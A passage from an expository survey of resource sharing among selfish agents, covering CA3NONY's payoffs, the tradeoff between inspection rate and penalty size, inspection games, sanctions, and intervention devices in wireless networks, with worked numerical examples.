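EXP3's scores equal R/N, the Jain index of a fixed allocation in which the same R agents always win and the rest get nothing. CEXP3's jump to 0.96 with 16 resources probably reflects how rarely its agents succeeded. They collided almost all the time at that size, and rare, scattered successes can be spread quite evenly. Similarly, when Cigler and Faltings added noise to the signal in their own simulations, the Jain index rose only when throughput fell.

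### When taking part does not pay

The design does less well on payoffs. The next table gives the average total payoff per agent at a discount factor of 0.99, where each collision reduces an agent's payoff by 1 before discounting. All future steps together have a weight of 100, so an agent that collided at every step would score −100. The first row is a calculated benchmark in which the agents rotate perfectly from the first slot.

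| Resources | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rotation | 50.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| CA3NONY | 45.4 | 15.7 | −5.3 | −23.0 |
| EXP4 and EXP4.P (average) | −59.0 | −81.0 | −90.7 | −95.4 |
| EXP3 and CEXP3 (average) | −72.4 | −93.1 | −99.8 | −100.0 |

CA3NONY beats the bandit algorithms in every case, but with 8 or 16 resources its agents' average score is negative. An agent that always yielded would do better, scoring 0, so courtesy is not approximately a best response in these larger systems at this discount factor. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that courtesy is rational when the discount factor is high enough, a condition that fails in half of the main test cases.

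The losses have two causes. First, agents in larger systems get their turn less often, so they gain less from settling. With 16 resources and 256 agents, even perfect rotation is worth only 6.3. Second, agents lose more while learning. The gap between CA3NONY and perfect rotation grows from about 5 with two resources to about 29 with sixteen. Collisions count almost in full because they come first, while the later accesses they lead to are discounted. An access 300 steps away is worth about 5% of one now.

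An agent that can choose when to join can do better than staying out for ever. The quota always leaves a place for it, so it can wait until the others have stopped colliding and then look for the free place. But if every agent waits, nobody starts. A designer could make participation compulsory or pay agents to join, but the model does not include a budget for payments.

Danassis and Faltings respond by assuming that delay does not hurt agents at first. During an initial indifference period, an access now is worth the same as an access later in the period. For example, a wireless sensor's reading may stay useful for a certain time, and the sensor can send it at any point within that time without loss. They let the period grow in proportion to R · N · K and show that the chance that the agents have not settled by its end approaches zero as the number of agents per resource grows.

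With an indifference period, the payoffs become 53.3, 79.0, 502.5 and 4,057.5, all positive and close to what perfect rotation would give. These figures are consistent with a period of exactly R · N · K steps, after which discounting starts. On that assumption, perfect rotation with 16 resources would yield about 4,102, so an agent loses about 45 while learning. With one access every 16 steps, it recovers that loss after about 720 steps. By the same arithmetic, an agent without an indifference period would break even with a constant discount factor of about 0.9986.

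Whether such patience is realistic depends on how long a slot lasts. For 16 resources and 256 agents, R · N · K is 65,536 steps. If a slot lasts a millisecond, that takes about a minute, which many devices can wait. If the resources are parking spaces that cars occupy for an hour, it takes more than seven years. Danassis and Faltings suggest that self-driving cars could run the protocol as a simulated negotiation, exchanging messages before anyone drives to a space. A collision would then waste only a message, and the whole learning phase might take seconds.

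### The cost of listening

In the results so far, monitoring a resource is free. Danassis and Faltings also ran a version in which every check costs as much as a collision:

| Resources | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free monitoring | 45.4 | 15.7 | −5.3 | −23.0 |
| Paid monitoring | 20.0 | −22.4 | −50.6 | −72.6 |
| Paid monitoring, with indifference period | 23.8 | −55.5 | −1,337.1 | −26,723.9 |

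In this version, the indifference period increases the losses when there are four or more resources, which suggests that the agents keep losing after they have settled.

The loss follows from the rule. An agent that has found its place still has "yield" in its table for the signal values before its turn, so it keeps checking resources in those slots every cycle. After its turn it mostly rests, because the table usually still names a resource that the quota keeps it from trying. An agent therefore monitors in about half of the other K − 1 slots. Each check lowers its payoff by 1, so it earns 1 − (K − 1)/2 per cycle, which is negative when K exceeds 3. For K = 16 this is −0.41 per step, or about −26,600 over the indifference period, close to the reported loss.

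This loss is avoidable. A settled agent has no use for a second place, so it could stop monitoring after a few successful cycles and start again only when it collides. Or the authority could do the sensing itself and broadcast which resources are free. The assumed payoff deduction for each check is also high, since listening to a channel may well take less energy than a failed transmission. With K = 16, though, the deduction has to be less than about 0.13 per check for a settled agent to have a net gain under the rule as written.

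### Conditions outside the tests

The simulations assume that the authority detects every violation, never accuses an agent wrongly, imposes a sanction that never fails, and costs nothing to run. The payoffs above would be lower if agents had to pay for the authority.

The design also assumes a fixed population. If new agents arrive and there are no spare places, the signal needs more values and the agents have to learn again. If an agent leaves, one place in every cycle goes unused until someone else joins, because each remaining agent can still have only one access. The unused place may move if an agent claims it and gives up a later one. Cigler and Faltings tested newcomers under their own rule, which has no quota. A quarter of the agents started, and the rest joined one at a time after the earlier ones had settled. With a single channel, when newcomers tried every slot, the last quarter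 to join got about 4.5 times the throughput of the first quarter. When newcomers tried only as many slots as a typical existing agent used, the last quarter got about a fifth as much as the first. A quota of one access per cycle would rule out both outcomes.

Their other tests indicate roughly how much disturbance the underlying rule can take. With 32 agents, one channel and 32 signal values (as CA3NONY would also use), throughput fell to that of random transmission when each agent had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of restarting with a blank table. Throughput also dropped sharply once about 1% of the feedback on successes and free channels was wrong. Misreading the signal did less harm, as throughput fell only when agents misread it about 10% of the time.

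### Rivals and successors

The EXP algorithms used for comparison date from 2002 and 2011 and were not designed for this game. The results show that a convention built for a problem can beat general-purpose learning by a wide margin, but they don't show how CA3NONY would compare with other specialised methods. Some already existed, including an algorithm from Lugosi and Mehrabian's *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018) that quickly reaches an approximate equilibrium in anti-coordination games.

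A year after CA3NONY, Boursier (2020) showed in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* that selfish players can sometimes manage without an authority. When players can observe collisions, they can use "grim trigger" strategies, which punish any deviation permanently. If each option is worth the same to every player, though some options may be better than others, the loss from learning is comparable to that of the best centralised method. But Boursier also proved impossibility results for players who see only their own rewards and for cases where the value of each option varies arbitrarily between players.

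Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) later tested whether agents could learn to take turns without a built-in convention. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, they simulated a fishery with up to 64 boats and no authority, quotas or sanctions. Each boat was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and it observed only its own last effort and catch. In some runs the boats could also see a number that cycled through as many values as there were boats and was unrelated to the fish.

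The signal raised the total catch by 258% on average across the settings reported, and widened the range of conditions in which the boats avoided wiping out the stock. In one run with four boats, two learned to fish on the first and third signal values and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, in the same conditions, all four fished all the time at about 40% effort. With a signal that had more values than there were boats, two boats learned to alternate and then stop fishing for a step, which may have let the stock recover.

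This result is more hopeful than that of Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose simple learners did worse than chance at taking turns, but the tasks differ. A fishery is divisible, so two boats that go out together both catch something, and overfishing hurts the boat that does it as well as the others. All the boats also learned by the same method, so the experiment did not test an agent set on taking more than its share. The result also depended on the learning algorithm. Danassis and colleagues report that with a different one, DDPG, they found no sustainable policy in any setting, with or without the signal.

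The assumption that all resources are equally good for all agents has proved harder to drop. Danassis's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Multi-agent Coordination and Resource Sharing* (2022), addresses it mainly with a heuristic called ALMA, meant for systems of up to a million agents. Under ALMA, an agent is more likely to back off from a contested resource if it has a good alternative, which leaves the resource to an agent that may not. Agents don't have to reveal their preferences, but they do have to follow the rule honestly, and an agent with good alternatives can gain by acting as if it had none. In 2019, Danassis and Faltings described the heuristic as suitable for cooperative agents but not for strategic ones. A quota of one access per cycle doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can keep to it and still hold out for the best resource every time.

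## Setting the inspection rate and the penalty

CA3NONY assumes that the authority notices every extra access. Most authorities can check only a sample, so each penalty also has to make up for the violations they miss.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent gains g from breaking a rule. The authority catches it with probability p and then imposes a penalty that costs the agent f, and the agent keeps its gain either way. If it cares only about its average payoff, it has no reason to break the rule as long as

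p · f ≥ g.

With a gain of 1 and an inspection rate of 25%, the penalty has to be at least 4. (The inspection rate equals p only if inspections never miss a violation.)

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces this kind of formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Its modern form comes from Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker treats offending as an ordinary choice, in which a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of the same time and resources.

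Economists usually base the penalty on the harm h that a violation does, so the right fine is h/p, where p is the inspection rate. Suppose an extra access deprives another agent of a benefit worth 1 and the inspection rate is 25%. A fine of 4 then deters every agent that would gain less than 1, but a device with an emergency call worth 9 still makes the call and pays 1 on average. The authority would have to raise the fine to at least 36 to stop that call as well.

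Becker's most famous conclusion is that if offenders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, the authority can save money by checking less (a lower p) and fining more (a higher f). Catching more offenders takes more police and courts, but a higher fine costs society almost nothing, because the money only changes hands. With 10,000 uses a day and a gain of 1 from each violation, a penalty of 4 requires 2,500 inspections a day, and a penalty of 100 has the same deterrent effect with 100 inspections.

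Taken to its logical conclusion, this argument implies that the best fine is everything the offender owns. Polinsky and Shavell add that even with that fine, the authority should let some harmful violations happen. The last few offenders it could deter gain almost as much as others lose, so stopping them would achieve little and require more inspections.

### What limits rare checks and large penalties

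The most obvious limit on the penalty is that an agent cannot lose more than it has. If the harm is 1 and the agent's entire balance is 10, an inspection rate below 10% keeps the expected fine below the harm, however large the prescribed fine is.

Actual penalties are often far below even that limit. In 1995 the US tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns, and the usual penalty was 20% of the underpayment. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay about two cents for it.

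The best mix of inspection rate and penalty also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker notes a common view among people with judicial experience that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and early studies of seven kinds of serious crime in the United States usually found the same. In Becker's model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. Rare checks with huge penalties deter them less than frequent checks with smaller ones, even when p · f is the same. Risk-averse offenders are easier to deter with a large penalty, but Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine for them is generally below the maximum, because the risk is a burden on those who still offend. A program that maximises its average payoff is risk neutral, so Becker's advice fits it better than it fits most people.

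People also object to penalties that seem out of proportion. In Polinsky and Shavell's double-parking example, the right expected fine is $10 and each driver has $10,000, so the cheapest policy is to catch one offender in a thousand and fine them the full $10,000. If the public will not accept a fine above $100, the authority has to catch one in ten. *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources* (Velez, Murphy and Stranlund, 2006) cites an experiment by Beckenkamp and Ostmann in which moderate sanctions reduced overuse of a shared resource but higher ones could increase it, perhaps because participants thought them unfair.

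A severe penalty can also lower the chance that the authority will impose it, because juries may hesitate to convict and offenders may try harder to hide. Mistakes are another reason to limit the penalty, since an agent punished in error suffers all of it.

Finally, agents respond to the inspection rate they expect, which may differ from the real one. At a rate of 1%, an agent that learns only from its own experience will break the rule a hundred times on average before its first penalty. Becker's policy therefore works better if the authority announces the rate and agents believe it.

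### How long a suspension has to be

When agents have no money to pay fines, the natural sanction is to suspend their access. How much a suspension hurts an agent depends on how much the agent values the future, so the deterrence condition has to include the discount factor.

Take a cycle of four steps in which each agent may have one access worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent makes one extra, uncontested access, also worth 1. If the authority catches it, the agent loses its turn in the next m cycles, starting four steps later. Valued at the time of the violation, those turns are worth

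0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + … + 0.99^(4m) = 24.4 · (1 − 0.99^(4m)).

This loss, multiplied by the inspection rate, has to be at least 1:

| Inspection rate | Loss needed | Shortest suspension that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 cycles |
| 50% | 2 | 3 cycles |
| 25% | 4 | 5 cycles |
| 1 in 8 | 8 | 10 cycles |
| 1 in 16 | 16 | 27 cycles |
| 5% | 20 | 43 cycles |
| 4% | 25 | none |

When the inspection rate is high, halving it roughly doubles the required suspension. As the rate falls, the suspension has to grow much faster, because the agent cares less about turns further in the future. The agent loses only 24.4 from permanent exclusion, so no suspension is long enough when the inspection rate is below about 4.1%.

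That threshold depends heavily on the agent's patience. With a discount factor of 0.999 it falls to 0.4%, but with 0.9 it rises to 52%, so checking every second access would not deter the agent even if the penalty were permanent exclusion. Patient agents, for whom courtesy is already nearly a best response under CA3NONY, can therefore be deterred with fewer inspections.

An authority whose budget falls below the threshold can still deter some agents by concentrating its inspections on them. Polinsky and Shavell mention this approach, with the example of targeting taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters. Suppose the authority can afford to inspect 3% of the uses made by 16 equally active agents. If it spreads the inspections evenly, it deters nobody. If it announces that it will check only ten of the agents, it can inspect 4.8% of their uses, which is enough to deter those ten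 with the threat of exclusion. The other six can cheat freely, so the authority would probably want to rotate which agents it checks.

Suspending an agent may leave its place empty, a drawback that fines don't have. Polinsky and Shavell make a similar distinction between fines and prison, and conclude that the state should use fines as fully as possible before resorting to prison. By the same reasoning, an authority that holds a deposit from each agent should take the deposit first and suspend the agent only if the deposit is not enough.

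All this assumes that the agent cannot come back under another name. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that fines may be impossible to collect where agents can leave and rejoin under a new identity. Suspensions have the same weakness. An agent facing 27 cycles without access will pay for a new identity if that costs less than 16, so the price of a new identity caps every later sanction. The authority can raise the cap by charging a deposit or making newcomers wait, but both measures also burden honest newcomers.

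If neither is possible, the only remaining sanction is to cancel the violation. Alechina and colleagues analyse such a case, in which agents post content on a website. An acceptable post is worth 1 to the agent and a forbidden one is worth κ, which is more than 1. If a check finds a forbidden post, the system discards it and the agent gets nothing. The agent gains nothing by cheating if the system checks at least a fraction 1 − 1/κ of all posts. If a forbidden post is worth twice as much as an acceptable one, the system must check at least half of all posts, and if it is worth ten times as much, at least 90%.

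### An authority that would rather not inspect

The calculations above treat the inspection rate as fixed. But inspecting takes effort, so an authority that decides each time whether to inspect would rather not do it when it expects compliance, and the agent knows this. Game theorists model this situation as an inspection game, in which both sides choose at the same time.

Suppose an inspection costs the authority 1 and averts a harm of 10 if the agent is breaking the rule. The agent gains 1 from a violation that goes unnoticed and has a net loss of 4 if the authority catches it. The payoffs are as follows, with the authority's first:

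| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Authority inspects | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| Authority does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent always complies, the authority stops inspecting. The agent then starts to cheat, so the authority inspects again, and the agent goes back to complying. In the only equilibrium, both randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

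If the authority inspects with probability p, a violation is worth (1 − p) · 1 − p · 4 to the agent on average. Compliance is worth 0, so the two are equal when p = 1/5, and the authority inspects 20% of the time. If the agent violates the rule with probability q, the authority's expected loss from not inspecting is 10q. This equals the cost of an inspection when q = 1/10, so the agent violates the rule 10% of the time.

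If the agent's loss doubles to 8, the inspection rate that leaves the agent indifferent falls to 1/9, or about 11%. The violation rate stays at 10% because it depends only on the authority's own costs. The heavier penalty doesn't help the authority, whose total loss per use stays at 1. Its spending on inspections falls from 0.2 to 0.11, but the average harm from missed violations rises from 0.8 to 0.89.

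Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied this reasoning to criminals and the police and concluded that, in equilibrium, changing the penalty changes what the police do but not the crime rate. This contradicts the usual view that harsher penalties reduce crime. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same conclusion with two other models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two strategies.

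Other researchers have disputed the result. *Does Punishment Matter?*, a revision of the game that draws on British studies of crime, finds that severity may affect offending, though rewards for law-abiding people reduce it more reliably. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the result misleading for tax evasion, partly because the players' payoffs are not independent of each other. *A Fine Is a Price* argues that a higher penalty deters some offenders but can make offending more profitable for the rest, so crime may fall by less than the effect on a single offender would suggest. The same could happen on a radio channel, where an extra transmission is more likely to get through when fewer other devices are cheating.

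The result also depends on who gets the fine. In the example, the penalty hurts the agent without benefiting the authority. If the authority keeps a fine of 5, it has more reason to inspect, and the violation rate falls to 1/15, or about 7%. Doubling that fine would lower the rate to 5%, as would halving the cost of an inspection in the original example.

### Committing to an inspection rate

The most effective remedy is for the authority to commit to an inspection rate in advance instead of deciding each time. If it commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of uses, and agents believe it, their best choice is to comply. The authority then loses about 0.2 per use to inspections and suffers no harm, whereas it loses 1 per use in the equilibrium without commitment. Larger penalties also become useful again because they lower the rate needed. If the agent's loss is 8, a binding rate just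 above 11% is enough.

The promise to inspect is hard to keep, because once every agent complies, inspections find nothing and look like a waste of money. If the authority quietly stops inspecting, the agents return to the original game as soon as they notice. A visible random draw removes the temptation to stop. In their field experiments with Colombian fishing communities, Velez and colleagues drew one ballot per round from a bag containing the five participants' numbers and five blanks, so each participant had a 10% chance of being inspected and the experimenters did not choose whether or whom to inspect.

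The draw for inspection also has to come after the agents have acted. In the posting system of Alechina and colleagues, the organisation decides whether to check a post only after the agent has submitted it, because an agent that knew it would not be checked would always post something forbidden.

Their work also shows that a fixed rate may not be enough if other users do the inspecting. Checking posts takes effort, and the checkers receive tokens only when they find a violation. If nobody ever broke the rule, they would earn nothing by checking, so they would report that all was well without reading the posts, and cheating would become worthwhile again. Alechina and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement is therefore impossible when violations are deliberate, although a suitable design can make violations as rare as the organisation likes.

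### Inspection games in the laboratory

Experiments with people support some of this theory. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 178 participants at the University of Nottingham played in fixed pairs of one employer and one worker. They played at least 70 rounds, and from the 70th onwards each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. In every round the worker chose whether to work or shirk while the employer chose whether to inspect. A worker earned 20 points for working, 35 for shirking when not inspected and 15 for shirking when inspected. In the equilibrium for a single round, the employer inspects with 75% probability and the worker shirks with 75% probability.

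In the basic version, employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the prediction, but workers shirked only 46% of the time. At that inspection rate, shirking earned 21 points on average, slightly more than working, which means many workers passed up a small gain.

Other pairs played versions in which the employer could also punish or reward the worker after seeing what each had earned. The employer could spend up to 5 points, and each point spent raised or lowered the worker's earnings by 3. In the restricted versions, the employer could do this only after an inspection.

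| Version | Inspection rate | Shirking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 70% | 46% |
| Punishment, only after inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Punishment at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Reward, only after inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% |

Both punishments and rewards reduced shirking. On the simplest theory, neither option should have made a difference, because a purely selfish employer in a single round would never pay to punish or reward anyone, but over repeated rounds a threat or a promise can be credible.

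Punishment seems to have worked mainly as a threat. When employers could punish only after inspecting, workers who had just received the maximum punishment shirked in the next round 48% of the time, compared with 50% for workers who were caught but not punished. Pairs with habitual shirkers probably account for many of these cases, so the comparison may understate the effect. Rewards worked through regular use. When an employer gave the maximum reward without inspecting, the worker shirked in the next round only 2% of the time.

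This last result is of limited use to a monitoring authority, because the employers could tell from their own earnings whether the worker had worked and so could reward good behaviour without inspecting. The restricted versions are closer to the situation of an authority that learns what an agent did only by inspecting. In those versions, rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally, and punishment needed fewer inspections.

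An earlier experiment by the same researchers compared fines for non-compliance with bonuses for compliance. Standard theory predicts that bonuses in such a game encourage violations. In the numerical example above, suppose the authority must pay a bonus of 1 to every agent it inspects and finds compliant. Inspections then cost more, and the violation rate that makes them worthwhile rises from 10% to 18%. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) found in *Encouraging Compliance* that fines deterred non-compliance. Their briefing on the research, *Inducing Good Behaviour*, reports that bonuses did not make workers work harder and that the joint earnings of employer and worker were 19% higher with fines than with bonuses. The employers got the benefit, however, and workers earned less than they did without fines.

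### Graduated sanctions

A sanction can increase with the size of the violation, the number of earlier violations, or both. There is a strong case for increasing it with the size of the violation. If the authority inspects 25% of uses and suspends an offender for five cycles however many extra accesses it finds, it deters a single extra access but not three. An agent that takes all four steps of a cycle gains about 3 from its three extra accesses. The authority has a 58% chance of catching at least one of them, and a suspension reduces the agent's payoff by 4.4, so the agent's expected loss is only about 2.6. If the authority instead adds five cycles for each extra access it catches, the expected loss rises to about 3.2 and the agent does better to comply. Polinsky and Shavell use the term "marginal deterrence" for giving an agent that will break the rule anyway a reason to break it less.

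Harsher sanctions for repeat offenders are harder to justify on deterrence alone. Polinsky and Shavell give two arguments for them. An agent that expects to be tempted again has more reason to avoid a first offence, because a record raises the penalty for the next one. A record also helps the authority identify the agents that need stronger deterrence. But if the ordinary penalty already reflects the full harm, a repeat offender may just have unusually urgent needs, and a harsher penalty would stop accesses that were worth more than the harm they did.

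Leniency towards first offenders also has a drawback, because agents can exploit it. Suppose the authority gives only a warning for the first offence it detects and permanently excludes the agent for the second. A calculating agent breaks the rule until it is warned, and then complies. On average, it commits four violations before the warning at an inspection rate of 25%, and sixteen at a rate of 1 in 16. If agents can return under new names, they get another warning with each name. A mild first penalty makes more sense where many violations are accidental, or where the authority is not sure that it has caught the right agent.

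### Group sanctions

An authority that sanctions everyone doesn't have to find the offender. Suppose 16 users draw water from a shared tank, each may take one unit per cycle, and a gauge shows the total. An extra unit is worth 1, and the cycle length and discount factor are as before. If the authority closes the tank to everyone for two cycles whenever the total exceeds 16, an offender loses 1.9, which is enough to deter overdrawing without individual inspections. But if someone overdraws anyway, perhaps because of a faulty valve, the 16 users lose about 30 in total from the closure, over an extra unit worth 1.

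The threat also stops deterring users when they distrust one another. A user who expects somebody else to overdraw will lose the two cycles anyway, so it may as well take an extra unit itself. Adding two cycles of closure for each excess unit solves this problem if at most seven others overdraw. With more than seven, the added closure is too far in the future to outweigh the gain.

Total usage also can't reveal overuse when the quotas add up to the whole capacity, as they do on a fully shared radio channel. An agent there can take an extra slot that its owner left idle without pushing the total over the limit. Even where the total is informative, one user's excess may be offset by others who took less than their share. One compromise is to use the total only as an alarm and start inspecting individuals when it is too high.

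Group sanctions are easier to defend when the group can control its members. A company that runs delivery vehicles knows which of them overstayed at a charging point, so the authority can sanction the company and leave it to correct the driver or the software. Polinsky and Shavell note that penalties on firms still fall partly on shareholders and customers, whom few people would hold responsible. Strangers who share a channel have even less influence over an offender and usually cannot find out who it is.

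## Acting on imperfect observations

So far, an inspection could miss a violation but never wrongly flag a compliant agent. Many authorities have less reliable evidence. They may see only that a channel was unusually busy or a service unusually slow, and both can happen when every agent complies. An authority that punishes whenever it sees such a signal will sometimes punish innocent agents. If the punishment is a suspension or a service cut, it also wastes capacity that somebody could have used.

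False alarms weaken deterrence too, because an agent that may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. Suppose an agent gains 1 from a violation and the authority catches 25% of violations, so a penalty of 4 deters it. If the authority also penalises 5% of compliant uses by mistake, cheating raises the risk of a penalty by only 20 percentage points. The penalty then has to rise to 5, and compliant agents lose 0.25 per use on average.

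### Intervention games

Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications*, model an authority that has to act on such signals. A manager controls an intervention device, and the game runs as follows:

1. The manager announces a rule that links every possible signal to an action of the device.
2. The users, who know the rule, choose how much to use.
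3. The device receives a signal that depends on what the users did, perhaps with errors.
4. The device takes the action that the rule prescribes.

The device's ability to observe the users and its ability to affect their payoffs determine what the manager can achieve. Its ability to observe depends on which signals it receives and how closely they track the users' behaviour. The manager picks the rule that gives the best result when each user does what is best for itself.

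A type-1 device competes with users for the resource. On a radio channel, it transmits like any other user and interferes with their transmissions. A type-2 device controls the service itself, for instance by dropping packets. Users can't avoid either type while they use the resource, and the manager doesn't need to know how much they value money, as it would with pricing.

Like an announced inspection rate, the rule works only if the manager has committed to it. *Intervention in Power Control Games With Selfish Users* (2011) proposes programming the rule into the device and making the program hard to manipulate.

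### A threat that is never carried out

Park and van der Schaar use an example to show what perfect observation makes possible. Two users share a service whose quality is 12 minus their total use, and each user's payoff is the quality times its own use. If each uses 3 units, the quality is 6 and each gets 18. But a user that expects the other to use 3 units can get 20.25 by using 4.5. Without an authority, both end up using 4 units and getting 16.

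A type-1 device that sees the total and adds 0.52 units of use of its own whenever the total exceeds 6 reduces the most a deviating user can earn to just under 18. Both users therefore keep to 3 units, the device never has to act, and nothing is lost. Larger groups need a stronger device. It must be able to add about 9% of the users' intended total use for two users and 56% for sixteen.

Park and van der Schaar prove that when observations are noisy, no rule achieves the best possible result if the numbers of actions and signals are finite, every signal can occur whatever the users do, and the best result is not already stable without an authority. To deter anyone, the device must punish after at least one signal. Since that signal sometimes occurs when everybody complies, the device will sometimes punish compliant users, and every punishment lowers the total payoff.

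### Two users and a noisy signal

Their main numerical example shows how large the loss can be. Each of two users chooses low use (1) or high use (1.19). Service quality is either good (5) or poor (1), and a user's payoff is again quality times use. The quality is good with probability p if both users choose low use, 0.8 if one chooses high use, and 0.65 if both do. A gatekeeper sees the quality but not the users' choices. It can cut the service, which gives both users a payoff of 0.

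Without the gatekeeper, high use is always better for the individual. At p = 0.96, two low users would get 4.84 each. If one switched to high use, it would get 1.19 × 4.2, or about 5.00. If both switched, each would get 1.19 × 3.6, or about 4.28.

Suppose the gatekeeper cuts the service after a fraction c of poor signals. If the other user chooses low use, the two options are worth

low use: 0.96 · 5 + 0.04 · (1 − c)

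high use: 1.19 · [0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · (1 − c)].

They are equal when c is about 0.80. The gatekeeper can then get both users to choose low use, and each receives 4.81. The service is down about 3% of the time even though nobody misbehaves.

At p = 0.94, the strongest punishment is no longer enough. Even if the gatekeeper cuts the service after every poor signal, low use is worth 4.70 to a user and switching to high use is worth 4.76. The gatekeeper does best by having each user choose at random, with a 69% chance of low use. This works because the signal is more sensitive when the other user's use is high. Switching to high use always raises a user's own use by 19%. If the other's use is low, the chance of good quality falls by only 15%, from 0.94 to 0.8, so the user gains by switching. If the other's use is high, the chance falls by almost 19%, from 0.8 to 0.65, and the user loses slightly because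 1.19 × 0.81 is less than 1. With the 69% mixture, the gain and the loss cancel out. Each user gets 4.48, and the service is down about 15% of the time.

At p = 0.90, the same approach would yield 4.17, which is less than the users get with no authority, so the manager should leave the gatekeeper switched off.

| p | No authority | Best with gatekeeper | Ceiling | When it cuts the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
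| 0.90 | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.60 | never |
| 0.94 | 4.28 | 4.48 | 4.76 | after every poor signal |
| 0.96 | 4.28 | 4.81 | 4.84 | after 80% of poor signals |

The gatekeeper captures none of the possible improvement when p is 0.90, 42% of it at 0.94 and 94% at 0.96. A small change in reliability can therefore determine whether an authority is worth having. However, the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of better observation. Quality in this example is both the signal and what the users want, so a higher p improves the best achievable outcome as well as reducing false alarms.

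### Waiting for more evidence

An authority can also make fewer mistakes by watching for longer before it acts. In *Designing Incentive Schemes Based on Intervention*, Park and van der Schaar (2010) calculate the best observation time for five users who share a channel in periods of 100 slots. Each user should transmit in 20% of slots, chosen at random, but could transmit in 80%. The authority's device detects only whether a slot is idle or busy. It listens for the first t slots and can then jam the channel for the rest of the period.

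About 33% of slots are idle if everyone complies, and about 8% if one user defects. Observing more slots helps the device distinguish these cases but leaves it less time to punish. A defector gets four times the throughput of a compliant user, so after 25 slots it has as much as a compliant user gets in 100. Even a perfect test would therefore be useless if it took more than 25 slots. With the noisy signal, cooperation is possible only for tests of 2 to 20 slots, and the best length is 18.

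After 18 slots, the best rule is for the device to jam all the remaining slots if at most two were idle, jam 97% of them if exactly three were idle, and otherwise do nothing. Total throughput is then 0.37 packets per slot, 9% less than the 0.41 achieved if everyone complied and the device never jammed. This loss is small compared with that from all five users transmitting in 80% of slots, which would let hardly any packets through.

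Agents that interact repeatedly can accumulate evidence over time. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to randomise in certain proportions but see only one another's actions. A device that should transmit in 20% of slots will sometimes transmit in three slots in a row by chance, so a single run is weak evidence of deviation. The players therefore cooperate until a statistical test finds enough evidence of deviation, and then punish permanently.

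The paper offers two tests with different weaknesses. An "anytime" test runs continuously and keeps the chance of ever punishing compliant players below a chosen limit, but its guarantees cover only players that deviate in the same way throughout. A batch test examines each block of rounds separately and deters deviations of any kind, but it doesn't limit the overall chance of false punishment. If each block had a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63% after 100 blocks, and with permanent punishment, one is enough to end cooperation. Capitaine and colleagues compare their approach to financial auditing and to anti-doping programmes that track an athlete's biological markers over time.

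### Extreme and proportional rules

Both agents and sensors make mistakes. An extreme rule punishes any departure from the target with the device's full strength. When observation is perfect, such a rule can enforce anything that any other rule can, which makes it useful for working out what is possible. In practice, it can be very wasteful. Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users*, warn of large losses when a user makes a mistake or the manager receives a wrong signal, and they propose rules under which the punishment grows in proportion to how far the user exceeds the target.

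In the example where quality is 12 minus total use, the proportional rule adds one unit of interference for each unit of total use above 6. The next table shows the users' joint payoff when one of them accidentally uses more than its 3 units. Without the accident, the joint payoff would be 36.

| Accidental excess | No punishment | Extreme rule, strength 6 | Extreme rule, strength 0.52 | Proportional rule, capped at 0.52 |
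|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.0 | 0 | 32.8 | 35.4 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 0 | 31.4 | 31.4 |

The strongest device destroys the whole service in response to a trivial slip. Limiting its strength to the level needed for deterrence prevents most of this damage. When the slip is small, making the punishment proportional to it prevents most of the remaining damage. The capped proportional rule still deters deliberate overuse and is never harsher than the extreme rule of the same strength.

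However, the cap can leave both users worse off than they would be with no device. If each expects the other to use 3.83 units, the device is at full strength, and a user would have to cut its own use substantially before the interference weakened at all. Neither gains by doing this, so both stay at 3.83 and get 14.6, compared with 16 without the device. A proportional rule without the cap removes this outcome but punishes large accidents more heavily.

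*Intervention in Power Control Games With Selfish Users* finds the same pattern among radio users who choose their transmission power. Under an extreme rule, everyone transmitting at full power is always an equilibrium, because no single user can end the punishment by reducing power. A proportional rule can make the target the only equilibrium, but this requires a more powerful device than just making the target stable does.

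### Moving turns instead of wasting them

In all these schemes, a false alarm destroys something of value. If the agents meet repeatedly, the authority can instead respond to a bad signal by changing whose turn comes next. *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame, 2013) shows that two possible announcements, "good" and "bad", can be enough, and that the agents need not be very patient.

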